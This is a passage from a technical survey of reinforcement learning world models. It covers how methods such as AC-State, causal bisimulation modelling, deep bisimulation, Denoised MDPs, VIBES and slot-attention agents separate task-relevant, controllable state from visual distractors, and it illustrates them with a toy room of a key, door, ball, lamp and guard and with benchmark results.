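−log P(aₜ | f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊ₖ), k)

averaged over many gaps k, where the encoder f turns an image x into one of a limited set of labels. Among the encoders that predict equally well, it prefers the one with the fewest labels.

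AC-State recovered the nine positions of a real robot arm from images and actions alone, even though the arm moved in front of a television, flashing lights and drinking-bird toys. A one-step model merged three positions that were far apart, much as in the circular corridor, and a model trained to reconstruct the images merged positions that looked alike.

Efroni and colleagues prove a bound on how much data such learning needs. Their algorithm extends each known sequence of actions by one action and trains a classifier to predict which sequence led to an observation. If the classifier can't distinguish two sequences, they lead to the same endogenous state and the algorithm drops one. The data required grows with the number of endogenous states and does not directly depend on the number of exogenous ones. Adding ten blinking lamps to the room would multiply its total states by 1,024 without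 changing the number of endogenous states. The proof requires the endogenous part to be nearly deterministic.

AC-State's guarantee was too strong. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) gives an example in which the agent chooses between two lanes, each of which leads back to the start after two intermediate places. The agent's actions have no effect inside a lane. To infer the first action, a network needs the agent's lane but not its position within the lane. AC-State therefore merges the two places in each lane, and the resulting model can't predict when the agent will return to the start.

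Looking further ahead doesn't help here, because the first choice no longer matters once the agent has returned. In other tasks a longer horizon is enough, but it may have to be much longer than Lamb and colleagues assumed. If any state can be reached from any other in D steps, a horizon of 2D² + D is enough whenever any horizon is. For D = 10, that is 210 steps instead of 10.

Levine and colleagues fix the method by also training a model to predict the next label from the current label and the action. In the example, the label "left lane" is sometimes followed by "left lane" and sometimes by "start", so the prediction error disappears only if the two places that share that label get separate ones. They prove that with this addition, a long enough horizon and unlimited data, the encoder with the lowest loss is correct.

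The theory still assumes that the number of states is finite, that effects are deterministic, and that every state can be reached from every other. Lamb and colleagues note that these assumptions rule out continuous control and irreversible events, such as a robot getting permanently stuck.

### World models that use inverse dynamics

Recent world models use inverse dynamics without these guarantees, as one part of a larger training objective. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) uses it to control which parts of an image enter the model. Before encoding a 64 × 64 image, the model predicts an 8 × 8 grid of attention values from its previous internal state and dims the image where attention is low. A penalty on total attention pushes these values down. The model must also predict the agent's action from the change between successive encodings, which keeps attention high on the agent's moving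 parts. The model reconstructs only the dimmed image, so it doesn't need to store the background.

Islam and Huber compared their method with DreamerV3, the world model they had started from, on six control tasks. Its average return was higher than DreamerV3's with changing photographs in the background (490 against 397) but lower with plain backgrounds (708 against 777). On Walker Run with a plain background, the return was about a third lower (474 against 724), although they describe the plain-background results as a match. In a running task, the model's attention was concentrated on the cheetah's legs and left out its torso. Without inverse dynamics, the attention spread over the image.

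*CF-JEPA* divides the model's internal representation into 128 numbers for what the agent controls and 64 for everything else. When predicting the next step, the model uses the action only for the first group. Training also requires that a small network can recover the action from changes in the first group. Another network is trained to recover it from the second group, while the encoder is trained to prevent this. The agent plans using only the first group.

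The tests added coloured rectangles that slid along the edges of the image. With two rectangles, CF-JEPA moved a thin two-jointed arm to its goal in 48% of trials. A model that used inverse dynamics without dividing the representation succeeded in 10%, and a model with neither feature in 7%. On clean images, however, the model with neither succeeded in 86% of trials and CF-JEPA in only 61%. Splitting the representation may cause some of this loss. In a block-pushing task with nothing uncontrollable on screen, some information about the block seems to have ended up in the group that the planner ignores. Training with rectangles raised success on that task from 78% to 87%, apparently because the rectangles gave that group something else to hold.

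The cube task, one of the four, is a poor test of perception. Success did not change when the researchers hid the whole scene, because the robot's commands specify where its gripper should go and the planner needs only the goal image.

Comparing the predicted effects of different actions is another way to isolate what the agent controls. *Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) takes a model's prediction for each action and subtracts the average over all actions. If a kick would move the ball by 3 and two other actions would leave it still, the average is 1 and the differences are 2, −1 and −1. The lamp's predicted change is the same for every action, so its differences are all zero. The subtraction works on existing models without further training. It fails for distractors that change with the agent's actions, such as its shadow.

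*From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2025) compares the predicted result of each action with the predicted result of doing nothing. If an action affects only one variable, the ratio of the two predictions depends only on that variable, so the method can separate variables by which actions change them. It recovered the controllable variables from images of three small worlds, including one with a key and a door. It needs an action that does nothing and other actions that each affect few variables.

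### The harmless ball and the dangerous guard

All of these methods find what the agent controls, so in the room they would keep the ball and drop the guard. Keeping the ball wastes some capacity and could mislead the policy if the ball later behaves differently. Dropping the guard is worse, because the agent has to know where the guard is to cross safely.

The benchmark of Liu and colleagues cannot reveal this second error. Its added distractors never affect the reward or the robot's movements, and its true mask consists of the robot's own readings, which the actions can influence. Because no input is like the guard, a method that removed every guard would still get a perfect score. The rectangles and photographs in the other tests are equally harmless. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues added inputs that the actions influenced only slightly and that the tasks did not need. Keeping these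 inputs, which are like the ball, counted as a success, and the test found them all once the actions accounted for about 5% of their variation.

The theory of exogenous block MDPs avoids the problem by assuming that the exogenous part of the state, e, never affects the task. Lamb and colleagues count an obstacle in the robot's way as part of s, the state to keep. A guard who physically stops the agent would therefore also belong to s. But if being captured ends the episode, this breaks the condition that there is always a way back. If the guard only takes points from the agent, he belongs to e. The reward then depends on e, and the learned representation is no longer enough for the agent to act well.

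Islam and Huber acknowledge that inverse dynamics may direct attention to the wrong features when the cues that predict actions differ from those that matter for reward. *CF-JEPA* gives the example of a person working next to the robot, a case that would require extending the model.

### Learning which variables affect which

To keep the guard and discard the ball, an agent needs to know how objects affect one another and the reward. Causal dynamics learning, a method from 2022, finds how objects affect one another by testing whether each variable helps predict each of the others. Its successor, causal bisimulation modelling (CBM), also finds which variables affect the reward. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, describes both methods.

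To test whether the key affects the door, CBM predicts the door's next state twice, once from all current variables and the action, and once with the key left out. It then computes the average of

log [ p(next door | everything) / p(next door | everything except the key) ]

If this quantity, called conditional mutual information, exceeds a chosen threshold, CBM draws an arrow from the key to the door. A single network can make both predictions by switching inputs off, so CBM does not need to train a separate network for every pair.

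Suppose the agent has the key on half of its attempts to unlock the door. The outcome of an attempt is certain if the key is among the inputs. Without that input, each outcome has probability 0.5, so the logarithm is log 2, or about 0.69. If 1% of all steps are attempts to unlock the door, the average is about 0.007, which is below a threshold of 0.01, so the arrow would be missed. If 5% of steps are attempts, the average rises to 0.035 and the arrow appears. An influence that occurs rarely in the data is therefore easy to miss, even if it matters a lot for the reward.

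CBM tests each variable's effect on the reward in the same way, then traces back from the reward and keeps everything it reaches. Causal dynamics learning has no such starting point. It keeps every variable that the actions can change, plus those that alter what the actions do. With a correct graph, the approaches sort the room as follows:

| Object | Affects reward? | Test of control | Causal dynamics learning | CBM |
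|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door | yes | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Guard who stops the agent | yes | drops | keeps | keeps |
| Guard who only costs points | yes | drops | drops | keeps |
| Ball | no | keeps | keeps | drops |
| Lamp | no | drops | drops | drops |

Wang and colleagues illustrate the third row with a traffic light. A car can't change the light, and the light doesn't change how the car moves, so causal dynamics learning would ignore it and the car would drive through on red.

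Their experiments include distractors like the ball. They added 20 variables computed from the robot's actions and 20 of pure noise, then trained a simulated arm to pick up or stack blocks. After training, they replaced every variable irrelevant to the task with random values the arm had not seen before. In the picking task, CBM succeeded 94% of the time before and after the change, while causal dynamics learning fell from 91% to 0% and an agent with no abstraction fell from 86% to 0%. On stacking, CBM stayed at 74% while the other two fell from 41% and 31% to 0%, so keeping a few controllable but irrelevant variables was enough to make a policy fail.

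Small errors in the graph can also cause large errors in which variables are kept, because tracing back through one false arrow into a relevant variable brings in another variable and everything that leads to it. CBM predicts each variable with a network that scores possible next values, which handles sudden changes, such as a gripper touching a block, better than a network that predicts the next value directly. In the block world, this raised the share of correct arrows from 87.5% to 90.5%, and the share of variables correctly kept or dropped for picking from 53.2% to 95.7%.

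CBM needs a list of meaningful variables, so it does not work directly on images. It also assumes that variables at the same time step do not affect one another and that nothing relevant is hidden. If the timer is hidden, the lamp may help predict where the guard will go next, and CBM would draw a false arrow from the lamp to the guard. CBM can also miss real influences when variables always change together. If the lamp reveals the guard's exact position at all times, leaving out either one does not make predictions worse as long as the other remains, so the test could miss the influence of both.

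### Recovering the rules of a game

The Causal Object-centric Model Extraction Tool (COMET), by Dillies and colleagues, looks for the equations that govern each object instead of only the arrows. It uses symbolic regression, a search through possible formulas for one that is simple and fits the data. For Atari games, it works backwards from what is on the screen:

1. An object detector finds the objects in each frame and records properties such as their positions.
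2. Symbolic regression matches each property to a value in the game's memory. For example, the ball's height might equal one memory value minus 14.
3. A second search finds how that value changes. If it grows at each step by the amount stored in another memory value, the second value is the ball's vertical speed.
4. COMET adds the new value to its list and repeats the search until no unexplained values remain.
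5. A language model labels the values with their likely meanings.

The data came from a person playing one episode of about 8,000 steps in each of the games Pong and Freeway. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road with ten cars, COMET correctly found that some cars move only every third or fourth frame and that the game uses counters to time them. But it also included a memory value in the cars' equations because that value equals −1 throughout normal play. When the researchers changed this value, the cars' speed stayed the same.

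Like the wrong rule for the opponent in Pong, this equation fits the recordings but fails under intervention. Dillies and colleagues made such interventions by hand to check the results, and plan to build them into the method. They can intervene because COMET has access to the game's memory, which an agent in the real world would not have. COMET also doesn't use the reward. It would produce equations for the ball and the lamp just as it would for the key, and someone would still have to trace back from the reward to find which ones matter.

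*Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that learns from images how objects influence each other. The method first represents each object in the image as a learned vector, called a slot. It then learns a separate graph for each moment, with arrows between the objects that are interacting at that moment. An object's next state is the sum of what it would do alone and the effects of its current neighbours in the graph. In a room with a narrow doorway, a ball would be linked to the agent only while the ball was in the agent's way, whereas a single fixed graph would have to include that link all the time or not at all.

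The method also uses the graph to choose actions. One policy selects which two objects should interact next, and another carries out the interaction. To put a kettle on a stove, the robot first moves its arm to the kettle and then moves the kettle to the stove. In the room, the agent would similarly go to the key and then bring the key to the door.

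## Learning relevance from rewards and values

A method that keeps only what the agent controls will keep the ball and drop the guard. Rewards can correct both mistakes, because the guard affects them and the ball doesn't. Extracting this information from images is hard when a reward may arrive long after the agent sees the objects that made it possible.

### Too much and too little

World models often learn by reconstruction. An encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the encoding, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the image from it. Such a model is more likely to encode a lamp that lights half the room than a key that covers ten pixels.

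Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, measured how much this hurts performance. They trained half-size, normal and double-size versions of Dreamer, a world model that learns by reconstruction and trains its policy on imagined futures, to make a simulated cheetah run. Size hardly mattered with a plain background. With a complex background, all three versions did much worse, and the larger ones did better than the smaller ones. The cheetah's task was the same in both cases, so the background must have been using up the model's capacity.

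Freed and colleagues also point out a problem with Dreamer's assumption that the encoding holds everything from the past that could help predict the current image. If the guard walks in front of a poster, the encoding has to store the poster's appearance until the poster is visible again.

An encoding trained to predict only the next reward can instead leave out too much, such as the key, which matters only for later rewards. Fu and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that earns rewards for moving forward. Its centre of mass is enough to predict the reward, but choosing the next action may require the pose of its whole body.

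Predicting the value of a state would account for later rewards. However, agents usually learn values by bootstrapping, which means they use their own estimate of the next state's value as part of the training target. Fu and colleagues warn that this can make the training signal unstable.

Zhang and colleagues propose that an encoding should predict both the reward and its own future. The reward depends on whether the door is open, so the encoding has to include the door. To predict whether the door will be open at the next step, it also has to include the key, so the method traces back from the reward to the key without needing a causal graph.

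### Deep bisimulation for control

Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a method called deep bisimulation for control (DBC). DBC trains the encoder so that the distance between two encodings shows how far the states are from being bisimilar, that is, from having the same rewards and equivalent futures. For two recorded steps i and j, with encodings z, actions a and rewards r, the loss is

J = ( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ W₂(P(· | zᵢ, aᵢ), P(· | zⱼ, aⱼ)) )²

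The first term is the distance between the encodings, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. The loss is zero when this distance equals the difference in reward plus γ times the distance between the predicted distributions of the next encodings. P is a learned model that predicts the next encoding as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and W₂ is a version of the earth mover's distance that has a simple formula for Gaussians.

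Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent follows the best plan in the room without the guard. "Door open" and "finished" should be 1 apart, because only the first leads to an immediate reward. "Key in hand" and "door open" should be 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 apart. "No key" and "key in hand" give the same immediate reward but lead to "key in hand" and "door open" respectively, so they should be 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 apart. States that differ only in the lamp should be 0 apart.

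The loss differs from true bisimulation because it compares only the actions the agent took, not every possible action, so the distances depend on the current policy. If the agent never uses the key, having it doesn't change the rewards, so the target distance between otherwise identical states with and without the key is 0. "Denoised MDPs" (Wang et al.) notes that this version loses bisimulation's guarantee.

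The loss also mixes two kinds of distance. W₂ uses straight-line distance, while the first term adds up the differences in each coordinate. If two encodings differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, their summed distance is 2 and their straight-line distance is about 1.41. Freed and colleagues say that substituting one distance for the other is incorrect, and they blame it for poor results with unfamiliar distractors.

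Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated control tasks with three kinds of background. With plain backgrounds, a method that learned by reconstruction generally did best. When coloured circles drifted behind the robot, DBC's performance stayed about the same while that of the other methods began to decline. With natural videos, DBC did substantially better than the others. An agent trained with the circles could also handle the videos without further training.

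In a driving simulator, the DBC agent drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for an agent that learned directly from the images and 107 for DeepMDP, another method that learns an encoding. However, DeepMDP's crashes were less severe than DBC's.

Later comparisons were much less favourable for DBC. In tests by Wang and colleagues on three tasks with video backgrounds, DBC averaged 188 points out of 1,000, while Dreamer, which reconstructs the whole image, averaged 228. With plain backgrounds, DBC averaged 297 and Dreamer 849, so distractors explain only part of DBC's weakness.

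### Splitting the state

Task Informed Abstractions, the method of Fu and colleagues, keeps reconstruction but puts the distractors in a separate model. The task model has to predict the reward. The distractor model has to avoid helping with this: a small network tries to predict the reward from its encoding, and the distractor model learns to make that network fail. Each model produces an image, and a learned mask M, with values between 0 and 1, blends them pixel by pixel:

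reconstruction = M · (task image) + (1 − M) · (distractor image)

The distractor model must also reconstruct the whole image by itself. Otherwise, it could encode nothing while the task model encoded everything. The policy receives only the task model's encoding.

In a test with coloured blocks, Dreamer often mistook a yellow distractor for the blue block it had to move. The task model picked out the blue block and its goal. The method's lead over its rivals grew with the number of distractors. The method also beat an improved version of Dreamer on six unmodified Atari games, which have distractors of their own.

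The mask works for a cheetah in front of a video, but it can't separate out camera shake, which moves the cheetah and the background together. The reward test can also fail. Suppose the guard is equally likely to be at either end of the room, and the agent crosses at a random end. The guard's position alone doesn't predict whether the agent will succeed, so the distractor model could capture the guard without making the reward any easier to predict. Wang and colleagues found a similar failure in Reacher, where a robot arm has to reach a randomly placed ball. The distractor model could capture the arm, even though the reward depends on the distance between the arm and the ball.

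Denoised MDPs, the method of Wang and colleagues, divides the encoding by control as well as reward. It has three parts:

- x, which depends on its own past and the agent's actions
- y, which depends only on its own past
- z, which can depend on everything but affects only itself

The reward is the sum of one term that depends on x and another that depends on y, but the policy uses only x. The lamp can go in y because it affects the reward but the policy doesn't need it as an input, and the ball can go in z because it doesn't affect the reward. A guard who can catch the agent has to be in x, because the policy needs information about the guard to avoid being caught.

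This structure alone would also allow x to hold everything. The training loss therefore penalizes information, measured by how much the encoding of a new image differs from the model's prediction, and penalizes it less in y and z. If the penalty rate for y and z is a quarter of the rate for x, an unexpected blink of the lamp adds four times as much to the loss in x as in y. In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues used a simpler version with only x and y, because the three-part version took longer to train and sometimes did worse. In that version, the ball has to be in x because the agent's actions affect it.

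They averaged the returns on three control tasks, with these results:

| Distractors | Denoised MDP | Task Informed Abstractions | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 801 | 770 | 849 |
| Video background | 598 | 407 | 228 |
| Video that also adds noise to the reward | 563 | 261 | 212 |
| Video and shaking camera | 254 | 152 | 99 |

The third row is the clearest evidence for dividing by control. The brightness of a background patch affected the reward, so a method that sorts only by reward must treat the patch as relevant. Denoised MDPs can put it in y, because it adds to the reward without changing what the agent should do. With the shaking camera, a competing method trained on randomly cropped images scored 390, well above all three methods in the table.

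*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) reports only moderate and quite variable performance for Denoised MDPs in its own tests with distractors.

Jha and colleagues sort the encoding of an already trained world model into the same four groups. To test the sorting, they rendered the same episodes of two tasks with different backgrounds. Before sorting, 56% of the change in the encoding for one task and 54% for the other fell in the parts that correspond to the reward-relevant groups. After sorting, these shares dropped to 21% and 26%.

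The separation is therefore incomplete, and nothing in the training objective keeps reward information out of the other two groups. The planner's reward predictor also takes all four groups as input, so a new background can still affect planning.

### VIBES

Freed and colleagues' method, VIBES, replaces reconstruction with a test of whether the encoding has lost anything important. If sₜ is the encoding at time t, training maximises the sum over all steps of

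log p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) + log p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − log q(sₜ | full history)

The first term favors encodings that predict the reward. The other two terms compare how well two networks predict the next encoding. The dynamics model p takes only the last encoding and action as input, while the adversary q takes all earlier images, encodings and actions. If the adversary predicts better, the encoding is missing useful information.

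Suppose the encoding includes the door, because the reward depends on it, but leaves out the key. The adversary's input shows whether the agent picked up the key, so the adversary can predict better than the dynamics model whether an attempt to unlock the door will succeed. Adding the key to the encoding removes this advantage.

The comparison also does not penalise objects for being unpredictable. If the guard turns at random, neither network can predict it, so leaving the guard out would not reduce the adversary's advantage. Without the adversary, the encoder could improve the dynamics term by leaving the guard out, although the reward term would discourage this.

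But the objective doesn't penalise keeping a distractor. If the lamp alternates between on and off, an encoding that includes it lets the dynamics model predict the lamp's next state as well as the adversary can. Neither network has an advantage when the encoding omits the lamp, so the two encodings get the same score.

Freed and colleagues prove that, with an ideal adversary, the objective equals a constant minus two penalties. One measures how much the history adds to the current encoding's information about the next encoding and the reward. The other measures errors in the learned models. If both penalties are zero and the data cover all histories and actions, any two histories with the same encoding are bisimilar. But an encoding that preserves the entire history also passes this test, and they write of their two theorems, "Neither result implies that distractors are discarded".

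The pressure to discard comes from a narrow channel, which the theorems don't cover. The encoder outputs 50 numbers, scales them so that the vector has length 1, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, the result can carry at most

25 · log₂(1 + 1 / (50 × 0.01²)) ≈ 191 bits

An uncompressed colour image of 84 × 84 pixels takes about 169,000 bits. The channel is far too narrow for a detailed video background, but it could easily carry the lamp's state, which needs only one bit. The noise also keeps the penalty above zero, because any encoding could in principle have come from any history. This matters little if the distances between encodings of different situations are much larger than the noise.

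### The Distracting Control Suite

Researchers had been testing such methods with different sets of distractors, which made results hard to compare. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) provided a common benchmark by adding distractors to six standard control tasks without changing their physics or rewards. The benchmark could play videos in the background, change the colours of objects and move the camera. Each distractor could stay fixed during an episode or keep changing, and researchers could adjust its strength.

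Agents trained without distractors performed fairly well with new colours but very badly with new backgrounds. Blending in an unfamiliar video at less than 10% strength halved the best agents' scores. Training with more videos improved performance on unseen ones only up to a point.

Distractors also lowered scores more in combination than their separate effects would suggest. In the easy setting with moving distractors, one agent kept 80% of its score with camera movement, 97% with colour changes and 87% with video backgrounds. If these effects had multiplied, the agent would have kept 68% with all three, but it kept only 42%.

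Freed and colleagues used this setting with all three distractors at once, training VIBES with four background videos and testing it with four others. The table shows average returns after 500,000 steps. HRSSM, from *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models*, combines masking parts of the image with a bisimulation loss. CoRe learns by matching its predicted encodings to the actual ones. Its scores come from earlier work. DreamerV3 is a later version of Dreamer.

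| Task | VIBES | HRSSM | CoRe | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 844 | 591 | 798 | 103 |
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 696 | 651 | 499 | 339 |
| Cheetah run | 489 | 454 | 423 | 309 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 670 | 688 | 713 | 33 |
| Reacher | 930 | 598 | 340 | 332 |
| Walker walk | 574 | 611 | 744 | 547 |
| **Average** | **701** | **599** | **586** | **277** |

VIBES had the highest average, and its lead over HRSSM was statistically significant (p = 0.022). Reacher was the only task on which VIBES significantly beat HRSSM, and that task accounts for 55 of the 102 points between their averages. DBC averaged 68.

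Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods do badly on Reacher because they concentrate on what the agent's actions affect. The target's position determines the reward, but the arm can't move the target. The target is like the guard in this way, except that it is harmless. An encoding that has to predict the reward must include the target's position.

Freed and colleagues also trained two altered versions of VIBES. Replacing the adversarial objective with reconstruction lowered the average from 701 to 417, although the walker improved from 574 to 639. This comparison tests the objective more fairly than the one with DreamerV3, whose network also differs in other ways. Removing only the adversary lowered the average to 606, still slightly above HRSSM, so VIBES keeps most of its advantage over reconstruction without it. They suspect that the adversary helps most when distractors hide part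 of the agent's body, so that a single image doesn't show the full state.

### Robot arms in real rooms

The results were less clear in Realistic ManiSkill, where a robot arm lifts a cube or turns a tap in front of images of real indoor scenes. Freed and colleagues compared VIBES with two sizes of DreamerV3:

| Model | Learned parameters | Lift the cube | Turn the tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 3.3 million | 562 | 757 |
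| DreamerV3, small | 0.7 million | 435 | 105 |
| DreamerV3, large | 10.5 million | 607 | 851 |

The large DreamerV3 scored higher on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.25 and p = 0.11). Six training runs per method are too few to conclude that the two perform equally well. DreamerV3 also took about twice as many environment steps (203,000 against 100,000), though both methods received about the same number of training updates.

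The comparison of the two DreamerV3 models suggests that reconstruction is not always a serious obstacle. A model with enough capacity can represent both the background and the task, as in Fu and colleagues' cheetah experiment. The backgrounds in the DreamerV3 comparison were also easier than the videos because they stayed still during each episode. Training and testing used the same 88 scenes, so the comparison did not test the agents on unseen backgrounds.

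Freed and colleagues tested how much background information the encodings retained. For each image they took from the cube task, they found the five most similar encodings from other episodes. With the large DreamerV3, 41% of these had the same background scene as the original image, compared with 8% for VIBES. The figure would be about 1% if the encodings contained no background information, so VIBES had discarded much of that information but not all of it.

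### Where rewards are a poor guide

Reward-based methods have little to learn from when rewards are rare. In the room, every reward is 0 until the agent first passes through the door. If DBC gives every image the same encoding, its loss on these data is zero, and VIBES does not penalize such an encoding for missing information either. If random exploration succeeds in one episode out of a hundred, the agent needs about a hundred episodes on average before any reward distinguishes the key from the lamp.

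Fu and colleagues expected their method to perform worse when rewards are very sparse. Early in training, the rewards are too sparse and noisy to keep useful information out of the distractor model, which can then take over the reconstruction and leave the policy without the information it needs. Freed and colleagues' manipulation tests used dense rewards, which give the robot frequent feedback, so they do not address this problem.

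A distractor that correlates with reward is harder to detect. Suppose the hidden timer controls both the guard and the lamp, so that each reveals whether it is safe to cross. An encoding can then predict the reward equally well from either, and the lamp may be easier to recognise. Nothing in VIBES favours the guard. Task Informed Abstractions would push the lamp out of the distractor model because it predicts the reward. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that when a common cause drives both a relevant process and a distractor, their structure must put all three in x. To learn that the lamp is unreliable, the agent would need rooms where it works differently.

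The data may also leave out the situations where an object matters. Suppose a cautious expert always waits until the guard is far away. The recordings then contain no captures, so an encoding without the guard can predict every recorded reward from the agent's position, the door and the expert's actions. An agent that keeps learning from its own experience will discover the mistake when the guard catches it, but one that learns only from the recordings will not.

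An encoder trained for one reward may be useless for another, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it will transfer if the new reward depends only on causes of the old one. They trained an encoder on a walking task, froze it, and successfully used it to train new policies for standing and running. They say the same encoder would not work for picking up objects, because the objects do not affect how well the robot walks.

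Even this claim about transfer is too broad for exact bisimulation. Once the door is open, bisimulation no longer distinguishes having the key from not having it. If a new task rewards the agent for carrying the key through the door, the encoding lacks the information the agent needs, even though the key was a cause of the old reward. Transfer between walking and running avoids this problem because mostly the same features of the body matter throughout both tasks.

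Freed and colleagues accept that VIBES must learn a new encoding whenever the reward changes. They contrast VIBES with large world models that learn from video without rewards, which keep information that a later task might need but require much larger networks and datasets.

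## Dividing a scene into objects and weighting them in the policy

VIBES compresses the whole scene into one list of numbers, and no particular entry stands for the key or the guard. An object-centric agent gives each object its own slot and can learn a relevance score from 0 to 1 for each slot, which sets how much that slot counts in a decision. This works only if the agent puts the key and the ball in different slots and scores the key higher because of its effect on the reward.

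### Slot attention

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced the method that most of these agents build on. It divides an image as follows:

1. A vision network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one per patch.
2. Each slot starts as a random draw from the same learned distribution.
3. The method computes a number Mᵢⱼ for how well patch i matches slot j, then divides the patch among the slots in the proportions Aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ), where the sum runs over all slots.
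4. Each slot takes an average of the patches, weighted by its shares, and a small recurrent network updates the slot with this average.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, three times in the original training runs.

Suppose a patch of the key has a match score of 2 with the first slot and 0 with the second. The first slot gets e² / (e² + 1), or 88% of the patch, and the second gets 12%. The first slot's contents then become more like the key, which raises its match scores with the key's other patches. If a patch's score with the first slot rises to 4 while its score with the second stays at 0, the first slot's share of that patch rises to 98%.

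Here each patch's shares add up to 1 across the slots, so every patch is used, and one slot's share of a patch can grow only if other slots' shares shrink. In ordinary attention, each slot's weights add up to 1 across the patches, so every slot could attend to the door and none to the key.

The random start matters because identical slots would receive identical updates and never separate. It also means the key may land in the second slot in one image and the fourth in the next.

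None of these steps explicitly involves objects. During training, a decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask, then blends the pictures according to the masks. Training reduces the squared error between the blend and the original image. Each slot can hold only limited information, so storing one coherent object per slot is usually an efficient solution. On images of up to six simple 3D shapes, the masks matched the true objects almost perfectly, scoring 98.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is full agreement. But in one of five training runs on images of block shapes, the method divided the images into stripes rather than objects.

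Like any other reconstruction training, this training is biased towards large things. A ten-pixel key could share a slot with the floor beneath it with almost no increase in reconstruction error.

### Objects that share a slot

Locatello and colleagues found that in simple images, the plain background usually spread across all the slots, which did no harm. They expected trouble with more complicated backgrounds and textures.

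One remedy is to reserve a slot for the background. Sheng, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Structural Scene Decomposition via Foreground-Aware Slot Attention with Pseudo-Mask Guidance*, do this in two rounds. The first round uses two slots to split the image into two parts, and the part with fewer than two of the image's four corners counts as foreground. In the second round, the method adds a huge number to the first slot's match score for every background patch and subtracts it for every foreground patch. That slot therefore takes the whole background, and the others divide up the foreground. This split could easily treat a door set flush in a wall as background.

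STICA, Nishimoto and Matsubara's agent, uses a simpler method, a separate learned vector for the background that stays the same at every time step. The decoder gives this vector a mask value of 0 at every pixel, so an object slot needs a positive value to take most of a pixel. If all five slots have a value of −3 at some pixel, the background gets 1 / (1 + 5e⁻³), or about 80%, of that pixel. If one slot's value rises to 3, that slot gets about 94%.

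A constant vector suits scenes where the floor, the horizon and the agent's own body look much the same at every moment. It could not store a video playing on the wall, so the object slots would have to represent the video.

When an object merges with something else, the relevance score can't separate them, because each slot has only one score. If the key shares a slot with the wall, a score of 0.9 lets both into the decision, and a score of 0.1 mostly shuts both out. Nishimoto and Matsubara saw a version of this when they removed the background vector. One slot came to represent the background, but it also contained faint traces of the objects, and the other slots contained traces of the background. The policy and value networks then spread their attention over the entire scene. Nishimoto and Matsubara suggest that the networks were using the traces of object information in the background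 slot.

Merging also happens when there are too few slots. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado and colleagues, 2026) tested slots as input for robot arms and identified merging in cluttered scenes as a main cause of failure. The room's five objects would fill STICA's five slots, so a poster that didn't fit into the background vector would have to share a slot with one of them.

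In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) tested how much a clean division into objects matters for control. They saved a slot encoder at several points in its training and trained a world model on each version, keeping the model design and planner the same. The task was to push a T-shaped block to a goal. Success closely tracked how well the slots separated the objects (a correlation of 0.96), but levelled off once the separation was good. The later versions had also trained for longer, so other qualities of the encoder may have improved too.

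In the same study, an agent whose encoder split objects across slots and mixed them with the background had a 74.7% success rate, compared with 84.7% with a better encoder. The success rate with the weaker encoder rose to 85.3% when the world model also received the agent's own position readings and had to predict some slots from the others. An agent can therefore make up for poor slots if it gets the missing information elsewhere.

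Dividing a scene cleanly into objects doesn't guarantee a good policy either. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) built a world model that used object vectors and predicted future images about as well as DreamerV3. But agents using it did worse than DreamerV3 at lifting a cube. They learned to reach the cube but struggled to grasp it. Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments of contact and found that the object vectors began to shift up to ten frames earlier, when the arm was close but not yet touching. They suspect that these shifts disrupt the policy, though they trained only two runs of each agent and did not test the explanation by removing the shifts. In the room, the same problem would occur as the agent reached for the key.

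### STICA's world model

STICA learns its slots, world model and policy together from scratch. Each slot is a set of 16 choices among 8 categories, so it can carry at most 48 bits. A transformer, a network built from layers of attention, predicts the next slots, the reward and the discount factor from the recent slots, actions and rewards. The discount factor is 0 when an episode ends, so a guard who ends the episode on contact would affect that prediction.

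Slot attention returns slots in no fixed order, so training first pairs each predicted slot with the actual slot it most resembles. These predictions exclude the background vector.

The world model then generates imagined episodes of 15 steps, and the policy learns from them. A second network learns to estimate values. Both networks are transformers that take only the current slots and one extra input, here called the decision token. The token's final state gives the action or the value. If the guard steps out of view, the world model can still predict his return from earlier slots, but the policy has to act without information about him.

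The relevance scores affect only the policy and value networks. The world model keeps predicting the ball and the lamp, so their slots would still exist if a new task made them relevant, but the agent would have to learn new scores.

### Attention weighted by relevance

A small network computes a score p for each slot. To turn the scores into attention weights, Nishimoto and Matsubara start from a fixed table G of which kinds of input may influence which:

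| Receiver | From the decision token | From a causal object | From a non-causal object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision token | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Causal object | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-causal object | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A second matrix, W, places each input in these three classes. The decision token has the row (1, 0, 0), and a slot with score p has the row (0, p, 1 − p). The product W·G·Wᵀ then gives a factor for every pair of inputs:

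- from slot j to the decision token: pⱼ
- from slot j to slot i: pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)
- from the decision token to any slot: 0

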